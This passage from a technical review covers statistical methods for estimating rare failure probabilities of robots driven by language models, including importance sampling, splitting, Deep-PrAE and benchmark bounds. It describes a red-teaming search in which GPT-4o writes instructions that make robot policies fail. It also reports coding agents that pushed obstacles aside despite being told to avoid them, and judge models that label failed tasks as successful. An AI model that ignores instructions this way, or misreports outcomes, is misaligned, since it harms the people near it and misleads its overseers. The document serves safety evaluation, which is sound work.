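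On the rarest rule, splitting overestimated the probability sevenfold, and its results were sensitive to the number of rollouts discarded. If that number was too high or too low, the run often reached a stage where every rollout had the same robustness, and it could not continue because there were no safer ones to replace.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to language models.

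### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Stage k draws rollouts with density proportional to

ρₖ(x) = p₀(x) · exp( −βₖ · max(0, f(x) − γ) ).

Failures keep their full density, while the density of safer rollouts falls exponentially with how far they score above the failure threshold. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. At β = 10, a rollout that scores 0.2 above the threshold keeps 14% of its density. The program starts at β = 0, where the distribution is P0, and raises β in steps that depend on the scores so far.

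A gradual penalty lets the program use the gradient of f to find which change to a scenario lowers the score fastest. The program moves the rollouts by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each scenario as a ball rolling over a landscape where likely and dangerous scenarios lie lowest. The ball's momentum carries it further than a random walk would. Raising β shifts the emphasis from likely scenarios to dangerous ones.

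Let Zₖ be the integral of ρₖ over all scenarios, so that Z₀ = 1. The failure probability is the product of the ratios Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, multiplied by the fraction of final-stage rollouts that fail. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from the rollouts of both neighbouring stages:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[ √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) ] / Eₖ[ √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) ],

where Eₖ is the average over stage k. The estimate is poor when the two stages overlap little. The program therefore trains a normalizing flow at each stage to map its rollouts to something close to a standard normal distribution. The mapped stages overlap far more, the ratios stay the same, and the rollouts also mix better in the new space.

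The method has an error bound. The overlap G between two neighbouring stages is the integral of the square root of the product of their densities, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If 1/G² is at most D for every pair, the relative mean-square error is at most

2KD/N

for K stages of N rollouts. With six stages, 1,000 rollouts per stage and D = 2, the relative error is at most about 15%. The tester can estimate the overlaps from the run itself. But the bound assumes many rollouts and good mixing, so it offers no protection if the run has missed a failure mode.

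With T moves per rollout at each stage, the method needs N(1 + KT) + 2KN simulator runs. For the same six stages and ten moves, that is 73,000 runs, or about $69,000 at the kitchen robot's price per run.

For each problem, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of runs, from 50,000 to 100,000. The table shows relative errors calculated from their mean-square errors over ten trials.

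| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing car, first controller | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
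| Racing car, second controller | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on every problem. Splitting helped a great deal on the test function and the rockets, but hardly at all on the racing cars. It did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failure region is so irregular that the rollouts mixed poorly. Other researchers had formally verified that car's controller for starts from rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed 16 times per million runs.

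The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target through gusts described by 100 numbers, and the acceptable failure rate was 10⁻⁵. Both designs failed more often than that. Neural bridge sampling could establish this with confidence for the first rocket, but plain sampling could not.

The racing simulator renders images and does not readily supply gradients, so the team fitted a Gaussian process to predict the score and used its gradient instead. The error estimates for the two racing controllers are less certain than the others because they include variation between trials but not consistent bias. The controllers had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to have a catastrophic run.

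## How an estimate can be far too low without showing it

If a run of importance sampling or splitting misses a failure mode, the estimate comes out too low, and the error bar computed from the same run doesn't reveal the problem. The cross-entropy method's estimate for Delecki and colleagues' pendulum was too low because it missed a failure mode.

### The underestimation theorem

Suppose the robot in the one-number example fails when X is at most −3 as well as when it is at least 4. The added region has probability 1.35 × 10⁻³, which raises p from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻³. A tester who knows only about the upper region keeps the proposal centred at 4 and draws 10,000 samples.

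The estimate will almost certainly be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a measured relative error of about 2%, but the true failure probability is 44 times higher. The proposal distribution produces a value below −3 about once in 780 billion draws, so the sample looks just like one from a robot that fails only above 4.

The estimator is still unbiased, because draws below −3 bring the average up to the right value over an enormous number of runs. Each of these draws has a weight of at least 485 million. If one turned up among the 10,000 samples, the estimate would exceed 48,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The true relative error, which accounts for such draws, is about two million per cent.

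Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this is a general problem. In their theorem, failure means X ≥ a or X ≤ −ka, where k lies between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred at a. The example above has a = 4 and k = 0.75. As a grows and failures become rarer, two things happen:

- The true variance, divided by p², grows exponentially with a.
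- If the number of samples grows only as a polynomial in a, the estimate settles near P(X ≥ a) with high probability, and the measured variance, divided by the squared estimate, also grows only polynomially.

A sample of practical size therefore gives a precise estimate of the probability of only one of the two failure regions. The size of the error depends on k. At k = 1, the two regions are equally likely and the estimate is half the true value. At k = 1.25 and a = 4, the missed region lies below −5 and contains less than 1% of the failure probability, so the estimate is only slightly too low.

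### Dominating points

To avoid the problem, a tester needs a proposal that covers every important part of the failure set. Dominating points make this precise. For a standard normal distribution in several dimensions, take a failure a and the plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin. The point a covers every failure x on or beyond that plane, which means

a · (x − a) ≥ 0.

No failure that a covers is more likely than a itself. The dominating points are a set of failures that together cover the whole failure set, and removing any one of them would leave part of it uncovered. In the example, they are 4 and −3.

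Arief and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is efficient, meaning that the number of samples required for a given relative error grows only as a polynomial in log(1/p). In the example, drawing half the samples around 4 and half around −3 gives a relative error of 10% with about 740 samples, compared with about 72,000 for plain sampling.

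Finding every dominating point can be impractical and is often unnecessary. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied a ten-step random walk that fails if it rises above a set level, which gives ten dominating points. Using only the most likely one, they estimated the failure probability at 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸. Using all ten, they estimated it at 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with a margin twice as wide. For a small image classifier, the search had found 100 dominating points after a week of computing, and more remained. Yet the estimates from proposals using 1, 20 and 40 of these points agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate.

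The result changed when the walk could also fail by falling too low, which creates two equally likely main dominating points. A proposal aimed at only one of them gave 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.6 × 10⁻⁸, about half the true value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Bai and colleagues regard this as a good estimate of the order of magnitude. But a factor of two could decide whether a kitchen robot close to its limit of 10⁻⁶ passes. Their argument also assumes that the tester has found the most likely failure, which the tester missed in the example with 4 and −3.

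### Deep-PrAE: an upper bound from an outer approximation

Deep-PrAE, Arief and colleagues' remedy, counts every scenario as a failure unless test results justify treating it as safe, so its estimate is an upper bound on p.

The grounds come from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Measure each input as a distance from its ordinary value. If a scenario fails, then any scenario that is at least as extreme in every input must also fail. It follows that if a scenario is safe, every milder one is safe too. The method then has five steps:

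1. Collect samples with any rare-event method, such as cross-entropy or splitting, and label each one safe or failed.
2. For each safe sample, mark the box between it and the origin as safe. Everything outside the boxes is an outer approximation, which contains the whole failure set.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe samples from failures, then shift its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the boxes. This gives a smoother boundary with fewer dominating points.
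4. Find the most likely point in the learned failure set, remove the part of the set it covers, and repeat until nothing is left.
5. Draw samples from a mixture of normals centred on these points, and use importance weights to estimate the probability of the learned set.

The last step needs no more simulator runs, because the network determines which samples count as failures.

In the one-number example, suppose the most extreme safe samples are −2.5 and 3.8. The outer approximation is everything beyond them, with probability 6.3 × 10⁻³, about 4.5 times the true p. If the tester has only the 10,000 draws centred at 4, there will probably be no negative samples. Every negative value then counts as a failure, and the bound is about 0.5. The tester can't use that bound to approve the robot, but can see from it that half the range is unexplored.

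Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a two-input problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method, using a single normal distribution as its proposal, found only one of the two points and underestimated p by about half, while usually reporting a relative error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds enclosed the true value, even though its first-stage samples came from the faulty cross-entropy run.

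The Deep-PrAE driving experiment simulates an automated car following another car for 60 seconds. The car in front changes its throttle by a random amount every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs, and a standard formula controls the car behind. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 samples. At the weakest brake setting, the jagged boundary of the boxes had 5,644 dominating points and the network's boundary had 42. The network's bounds were also tighter, with a third of the relative error. To check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, Deep-PrAE needed about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

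Splitting and cross-entropy with a single normal distribution both gave stable estimates, but cross-entropy with a mixture of 64 normals gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues conclude that the first two methods missed some failures. This is plausible, but the study had no true value to compare the estimates with.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper on Deep-PrAE, extends the method from normal inputs to other light-tailed distributions. In one test with five inputs, the system fails whenever the input point lies more than a set distance from the origin, so there are infinitely many dominating points. When the true failure probability was 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy underestimated it even with mixtures of up to 75 normals, but its relative errors were small, so the estimates looked reliable.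 Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds on the probability.

The guarantee holds only if the monotonicity assumption is true, as Arief and colleagues acknowledge. For the driving test, they checked the assumption by plotting five of the 15 inputs, two at a time, which supports it but doesn't prove it. In a kitchen, the assumption would often be false. A robot's arm might hit a child who walks into its path but miss one who runs past before it arrives. Different wordings of a request have no natural order from mild to extreme. For problems without monotonicity, Arief and colleagues suggest training a network to map them into a space where it holds.

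### A bound that doesn't need monotonicity

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) obtain an upper bound by limiting the importance weights. They take a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and bound the probability that a start drawn from P0 within this set leads to a failure in a more detailed simulator.

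The program first fits a Gaussian process to estimate roughly where failures occur. It then samples from a defensive mixture, drawing a share α of its samples from that region and the rest from P0. The mixture's density is at least (1 − α) times that of P0 everywhere, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

With this limit, the team can apply an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds an average using the variance measured in the sample. With probability at least 1 − β,

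p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1)(1 − α) ),

where p̂ is the importance-sampling estimate, N is the number of samples, and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes (zero for a safe run, the weight for a failed one). The last term allows for large weights that the sample happened to miss. The bound is valid even if the Gaussian process overlooked a failure mode. It does require independent samples, densities that the tester can calculate, and a P0 that lies within the chosen set. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company where one of the team works, adds that the guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate P0.

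The team tested a drone, described by 12 state variables, that had to stay within a height range for five seconds. It failed from about 1.37% of starting states. With a million samples, α = 0.15 and β set to one in a million, the new bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from an ordinary binomial test. In a car-braking test with a failure probability of 0.845%, using ten times as many samples shrank the gap between the new bound and the true probability about tenfold, but shrank the binomial test's gap only about threefold. The new bound's gap can't keep shrinking this fast indefinitely, because the samples from P0 keep the variance above zero.

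Both tests involved failures thousands of times more common than the kitchen robot's target allows. At the target of 10⁻⁶, the last term dominates the bound. Even if no sample fails, the bound at 95% confidence is about 10/N for α = 0.15, so certifying the target takes about 10 million rollouts and costs $9.6 million. The ordinary clean-run test needs 3 million rollouts. A tighter proof could reduce the constant 10, but only so far, because a mode that the Gaussian process missed may appear only among the samples from P0. A bound that holds even then must allow for a hidden mode with a probability of about 3/((1 − α)N).

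### Diagnostics based on the weights

Testers often check an importance-sampling run by its effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is low when a few large weights dominate. Computed over the failures in the one-number example, it is about 1,800 for 10,000 draws. It would be exactly the same if values below −3 were harmless.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, gives a more extreme case, in which a sampler matched one of eight clusters perfectly and missed 87% of the probability. Its effective sample size was still 99% of the maximum, because it fitted that one cluster so well that the weights were almost equal.

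Other weight checks also miss failure regions that the samples never reached. One fits a curve to the largest weights to judge how heavy their tail is. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) points out that this check gives a perfect score to a proposal that covers only one of two separate modes, and recommends starting several searches from widely spread points. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) counts how many of a run's proposals are effectively distinct, which can show that several have converged on one region. That is a reason to search elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether there are other failure regions to find.

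### Searching again

Repeated searches help if they are independent and each has a reasonable chance of reaching the missing mode. If one search finds a mode with probability r, then R searches all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴿ. Twenty searches have a 12% chance of missing a mode with r = 0.1 and an 82% chance of missing one with r = 0.01. Finding a mode with r = 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 300 searches. At 1,500 rollouts each, that would cost the kitchen robot's developer about $430,000. A mode that is common in use can still be hard to find, because r depends on the search method.

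Searches can agree with each other and still miss failure modes. In one of Xu's tests, 8 searches and 32 searches found the same four modes out of eight, so the list looked complete. A better warning sign is when modes that only one search found hold a large share of the probability, which suggests that other modes remain. Xu combined this sign with checks on whether the list was still growing, and accepted 16 of 60 test results. Fifteen of the 16 estimated the missing probability to within 0.01. Xu also proves that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries to a black box can rule out missing probability.

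### Adding plain samples

Plain samples can reveal a failure mode that every search has missed if the mode is common enough. The table shows the chance that they include at least one failure from a mode the proposal never reaches.

| Test | Mode with probability 1.35 × 10⁻³ | Mode with probability 10⁻⁵ | Mode with probability 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rollouts, 10% of them plain | 74% | 1% | 0.1% |
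| 10,000 rollouts, half of them plain | 99.9% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 extra plain rollouts alongside | over 99.99% | 10% | 1% |

The first column is the missed region in the one-number example. With 10% plain samples, a draw from that region has a weight of about 10 instead of hundreds of millions. One such draw raises the estimate from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, close to the truth. In the 26% of runs with no such draw, the estimate stays far too low.

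Uesato and colleagues recommended a separate plain run, which provides an independent comparison. In the example, it would produce about 14 failures, compared with the 0.3 expected from the faulty estimate. With so few failures, the tester needs to choose the confidence interval carefully. Bai and Lam (2023) found in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* that two common choices, the normal and Wilson intervals, are not always valid for rare events, although their widths are close to those of valid intervals. The exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

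Neither use of plain samples can reveal a failure that the simulator cannot produce, and both provide only weak evidence at the kitchen robot's target. Suppose importance sampling gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷, and 50,000 plain rollouts costing $47,500 produce no failures. The plain rollouts support only an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate could still be 600 times too low. A single failure would be much more informative, because if the estimate were right, the chance of seeing one in 50,000 rollouts would be only 0.5%.

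## Applying these methods to robots driven by language models

Stress testing and importance sampling need the density of the operating distribution P0, while plain sampling needs only random draws from it. Researchers could fit this density to radar records for aircraft and to traffic recordings for cars. For a robot that takes spoken orders through a language model, P0 also includes how people word their orders and the model's own partly random choice of words.

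### Where chance enters

| Source of chance | Example in the kitchen | Is its density known? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Someone says "pass me that" | No. Developers can log requests, but have no agreed probability for each wording |
| Scene | A child stands next to the hob | Not yet. Surveys of real kitchens could supply it |
| The model's sampling | The planner picks the wrong pan | Yes, if the tester can see the model's probabilities |
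| Physics | A worn joint lags behind its command | Partly. Developers can measure friction, wear and sensor noise on a fleet |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tester who can see those probabilities knows this part of P0 exactly.

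These random draws alone can decide whether a model's advice is safe. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same written fire scenario 100 times each at temperature 1 and had them choose a direction. The harder version mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. In that version, Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 runs, the documents in 32 and a server room in one.

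VLAs can make random draws too. π0.5, a widely used VLA, turns normally distributed noise into a short sequence of motions, as Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*. The density of that noise has a standard formula, but if each second of motion takes 70 random numbers, a three-minute task takes 12,600. Importance weights become unreliable when a proposal shifts that many numbers even slightly.

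Timing is a less obvious source of randomness. According to Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. If the network connection is slow, the arm travels further before a command to stop arrives. A simulator that pauses while the model runs leaves out this extra movement.

The density of a complete rollout is a product with one factor for each source:

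p₀(x) = p(scene) · p(instruction | scene) · ∏ₜ p(tokensₜ | history) · p(physicsₜ | stateₜ).

Every factor that the tester leaves unchanged cancels out of the importance weight. A tester who changes only how people move therefore needs a supply of realistic instructions, but not their probability density.

### The missing distribution of instructions

Robot benchmarks don't sample their instructions from what users say. CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, has about 400 instructions that crowd workers wrote for 27 tasks. RLBench creates instructions by filling in templates, and SimplerEnv has a single instruction for picking up a can.

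The choice of instructions changes the measured failure rate severalfold. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write new instructions for the same tasks. On CALVIN, the robot policy 3D-Diffuser failed 10% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 47% with the new ones. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, failed to pick up a can 24% of the time with the standard instruction and 69% with the new ones. Each figure is a failure probability under a different P0, and the study does not measure which P0 is closest to how customers talk.

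A language model could supply a density because it assigns a probability to any sentence, but that is the probability that the model would write the sentence rather than that a person in a kitchen would say it. Small differences between models also multiply across tokens. If one model gives each token of a 12-token request twice the probability that another does, it gives the whole request about 4,000 times the probability. And since people can ask for the same thing in thousands of ways, the probability of one wording is a poor estimate of how often they ask for it.

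The instructions people give also depend on the robot. Someone whose robot ignored "grab the pot" will try other words next time. Karnik and colleagues expect some of this adaptation, but point out that users can't easily tell which wording will work. A software update that changes which phrases work could therefore change P0 as well as the robot's behavior.

Testers with logs of real requests don't need a formula, because they can draw requests from the log. This requires robots already in use, and the first customers may not talk like later ones. A log can also miss rare requests. If a kind of request occurs once in a million, a log of 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not including it. People who choose their words to cause harm are a separate problem, because their requests don't follow a fixed distribution.

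### Which methods transfer

Falsification doesn't need a probability density, so it is the easiest method to transfer, but it needs a graded score, and robot benchmarks usually report only whether the task succeeded. The distance between a person and a hot pan, for example, can guide a search over people's movements. It is less useful for a search over words, because a small change in wording doesn't reliably cause a small change in behaviour. OpenVLA picked up the can when the instruction was to approach the table, locate the can and lift it carefully, but failed when "locate the can" was replaced with "extend your arm". Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in such failures.

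A tester can give each instruction a graded score by running it from many starting positions and averaging the results. The kitchen robot's rollouts cost $0.95 each, so 25 positions would cost about $24 per instruction.

Adaptive stress testing would have to include the log-likelihood of each request's wording in its reward. If a language model supplies this value and a typical token has a probability of 0.1, a five-token request scores −11.5 and a fifteen-token request scores −34.5. The search would favour short commands even if most people spoke in long sentences, because each particular long sentence is improbable. A more workable design is to draw a few hundred requests from a log and, for each one, search for the most likely physical failure by varying only people's movements and the sensor noise.

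With importance sampling, a tester can group instructions into categories and change only how often each category appears. Suppose 2% of logged requests are to hand over something hot or sharp, and these cause 90% of the injuries. The tester makes half of the simulated requests handovers of this kind, drawn at random from those in the log. An injury during one of these handovers then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and any other injury has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The tester needs to know the share of each category but not the probability of any particular sentence. At an injury probability of p = 10⁻⁶, this method cuts the rollouts needed for 10% precision from 100 million to about 23 million. The reduction is modest because the other 10% of injuries now have larger weights and come from about half as many rollouts. Weights can also be applied to the model's own tokens, as in some methods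 for estimating the probability of rare text outputs.

Splitting has to copy the planner's conversation along with the rest of the rollout. This is easy if the planner runs on the tester's own computer. It is harder over a live connection like the one Hansen and Xu describe, which streams continuous video to ER 2, because the tester would probably have to replay the whole stream for every copy. Random tokens help with splitting because they let copies diverge even when nothing else in the scene is random.

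When the robot confuses two people's names, the safety score drops too late to guide splitting, but the planner's written plan might help. A tester could add a stage, well before the pan moves, that keeps rollouts with the wrong person's name in the plan.

### Three attempts

Karnik and colleagues' method, Embodied Red Teaming, is a falsification search over instructions. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. GPT-4o receives a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short description of a task, and writes a set of instructions. The program tries them on the robot, puts those that failed into the next prompt as examples, and asks for more. In each round GPT-4o writes five sets, and the program keeps the most varied one. The search minimises

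Σ R(cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R(c) is the robot's success rate on instruction c and Div measures how much the instructions differ from one another. Every instruction has to describe something that is possible in the scene and that the robot's training covered.

GPT-4o's first, unrefined set of instructions cut 3D-Diffuser's success rate on RLBench from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspect that training on template sentences had left the policy unable to handle other sentences. On CALVIN, instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of GR-1, a policy the search had never used. This suggests that testers could search using a policy that takes little compute to run, then try the resulting instructions on one that takes more.

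Some of the failures may be due to the instructions, because nothing except the prompt to GPT-4o required them to fit the task. One of the worst-scoring instructions listed for pushing a block into a drawer tells the robot to find the drawer and open it fully, and a robot that obeyed it would have failed the task.

In the study's simpler safety test, a rollout was unsafe if objects fell off the table. This sometimes happened after harmless requests, such as rotating an object ten degrees in place. Karnik and colleagues give four examples but don't estimate how often this happens.

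Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, varied physical conditions instead of words: friction, joint error, obstacles, placement, and the object's mass, size, shape and balance. The robots ran a scripted pick-and-place program with no language model. Kim first spread 20,000 runs on two robot arms evenly over the ranges of these conditions, then ran another 10,000 on one of the arms in the region where it succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

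Kim then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the chance of failure from the conditions. When a random failure was paired with a random success, the formula gave the failure the higher predicted risk 78% of the time, up from 75% before the extra runs. This doesn't show that the boundary region was the best place for those runs, because Kim didn't compare them with 10,000 extra runs spread evenly.

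Sampling near the 50% boundary suits a robot that often drops things, but it is a poor way to measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, because such failures occur far from the boundary, in conditions where the robot almost always succeeds. On the arm that received the extra runs, only 0.35% of first-stage conditions had a success rate of 70% or more, so using the formula to predict a one-in-a-million failure would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

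Kim also tested seven VLAs on 68 fixed scenarios, and all seven failed every one. One of them, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO, a benchmark that uses a different simulator. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, layouts and cameras also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. The choice of scenarios can greatly change a measured failure rate. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, but the same type of controller on the same model of arm succeeded in only 33% of the evenly spread runs.

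RoboStress, a benchmark by Lee, Baek and colleagues, simulates a robot's mechanical faults: joint friction, slack in the gears, bending under load and errors in the correction for gravity. Seven scenarios combine these faults to represent heavy loads, temperature changes and wear. Each scenario covers 40 LIBERO tasks with 20 runs per task. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of runs without the added faults, but in only 49.1% on average across the seven scenarios, and in 29.5% when every joint was badly worn. Retraining the VLA during use, based on the gap between commanded and actual motion, raised the average to 56.6%.

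The team chose the severity of each fault by hand, so the average of 49.1% is not an estimate for any real fleet. If 1% of robots had joints as worn as in the worst scenario and the rest were in good condition, π0.5 would fail about 3.7% of tasks, rising to 16.5% if 20% were that worn. A developer could find the actual share of worn robots by logging the gap between commanded and actual motion on every robot. Lee, Baek and colleagues measured this gap on two real arms. It averaged 32.9% on a new arm and 35.0% on one that had been in use for a year.

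All three studies mainly measure failures to finish a task, which are common enough to estimate by plain sampling. None of them estimates the probability of a rare injury. Lee, Baek and colleagues state that their improvements are not safety guarantees.

### Deciding whether a rollout failed

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests of coding agents that control robots. Without extra safeguards, the agents pushed obstacles aside in most episodes despite instructions to avoid them. A simulator can detect this kind of failure because it tracks every object's position. For failures that depend on meaning, such as giving someone the wrong medicine, testers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge the recording.

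*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how reliably such judges do the simpler job of recognising whether a task succeeded. It tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of failures a judge catches and the share of successes it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones.

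The judges tended to label a task successful when the evidence was unclear. In one recording the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma 4's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemini 3 Flash missed 60% of 30 staged household failures in one run and 43% in another. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised its overall score by about two percentage points. A majority vote of the three best models gave a similar improvement but took about three times the computation.

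A judge's published accuracy can be misleading if the test set contains many failures. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised judge, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, which was high because about 80% of the original recordings were failures. On a balanced sample, it labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. If it behaved the same way on the kitchen robot, where nearly every rollout is safe, it would flag about 93% of the safe rollouts as failures.

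Even a far better judge would be inadequate for estimating how often rare failures occur. Suppose a judge catches every true failure and wrongly flags only 1% of safe rollouts. At p = 10⁻⁶, a million rollouts would contain about one true failure and produce about 10,000 false alarms. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate about 10,000 times too high.

In principle, the tester can correct for this. If the judge catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share a of safe rollouts, the share it flags overall is

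r = s·p + a(1 − p), so p = (r − a)/(s − a).

To estimate p to within 10⁻⁷, the tester needs to know a to within about 10⁻⁷, which would take roughly a trillion safe rollouts with correct labels.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's false alarms either. It gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the judge flags a rollout, whether or not the robot actually failed. If the judge flags 1% of safe rollouts under P0 and real failures are much rarer, the estimate converges to about 1% under any proposal that covers P0.

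People could review the flagged recordings. At a minute each, 10,000 recordings would take about 170 hours, which is manageable for a developer. But the 100 million rollouts needed for 10% precision would produce a million false alarms, which would take 17,000 hours to review. A judge that was wrong 23% of the time on both safe and failed rollouts, roughly in line with the best FailBench score, would produce 230,000 false alarms per million rollouts. Reviewing flagged recordings also wouldn't find the failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches 60% of failures, the estimate of p is 40% too low on average, and it leaves out any kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

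Physical measurements can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the tester asks the judge only about rollouts in which a hot or sharp object came within 10 cm of a person, and this happens once in 10,000 rollouts. A million rollouts then leave about 100 recordings, few enough for people to check them all without a judge. This works for burns and cuts, but a fire in the microwave would need a separate measurement.

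### What safety benchmarks can resolve

Many current safety benchmarks test whether a model understands danger, using questions or short simulated tasks. ASIMOV-2.0, from Google DeepMind, is based on reports of injuries treated in American hospital emergency departments and on standards for industrial robots. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe its three parts:

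- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury and the effect of a proposed action.
- 287 generated videos, in which the model has to identify the risk and the last moment at which someone could prevent the injury.
- 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a maximum weight, in which the model has to point only to objects the robot can handle safely.

The best models from three companies in September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were less accurate on videos, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. On the images, even the best model broke the stated limit 38.6% of the time. These figures are not failure rates in use, because the scenarios start from cases where someone was hurt, and the team rebalanced them so that common injuries would not dominate.

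ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July 2026, is closer to the planner's job in a real robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the planner refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close or hardware fails, keeps the VLA from attempting tasks it can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. A failure in any of these could plausibly lead the kitchen robot to injure someone, but a score also depends on how often each situation appears in the benchmark.

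The model cards published that month contain no injury or collision rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) mentions that the company tracked collision rates for specific robots, but it reports only task success rates, which reached 53.3% and 75.6% on two new types of robot. It recommends adding a reasoning model, collision-avoiding motion planning and hardware safety mechanisms around the VLA, so a collision rate for the VLA alone would not be enough to estimate the full system's risk.

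Other benchmarks are larger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, with 750 household tasks, and AGENTSAFE, with 8,100 hazardous instructions. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,632 tasks. The table shows the lowest upper bound on the failure rate that each test could support with 95% confidence, if the robot or model made no mistakes and the items were independent draws from P0.

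| Test | Items | Lowest upper bound | Multiple of the 10⁻⁶ target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire evacuation (Han and colleagues) | 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| ASIMOV-2.0, images | 164 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| ASIMOV-2.0, videos | 287 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| ASIMOV-2.0, written scenarios | 319 | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| SafeAgentBench | 750 | 0.40% | 4,000 |
| RoboStress, one scenario | 800 | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| EmbodiSafety | 1,632 | 0.18% | 1,800 |
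| AGENTSAFE | 8,100 | 0.037% | 370 |

Han and colleagues report a limit of 3.62% for a perfect score because they use a two-sided interval. The bounds are optimistic for benchmarks with similar items, such as AGENTSAFE, which derives its 8,100 instructions from only 45 adversarial scenarios.

Small benchmarks can still contribute to an estimate if the tester breaks p into parts:

p = P(hazard) × P(mishandled | hazard) × P(injury | mishandled).

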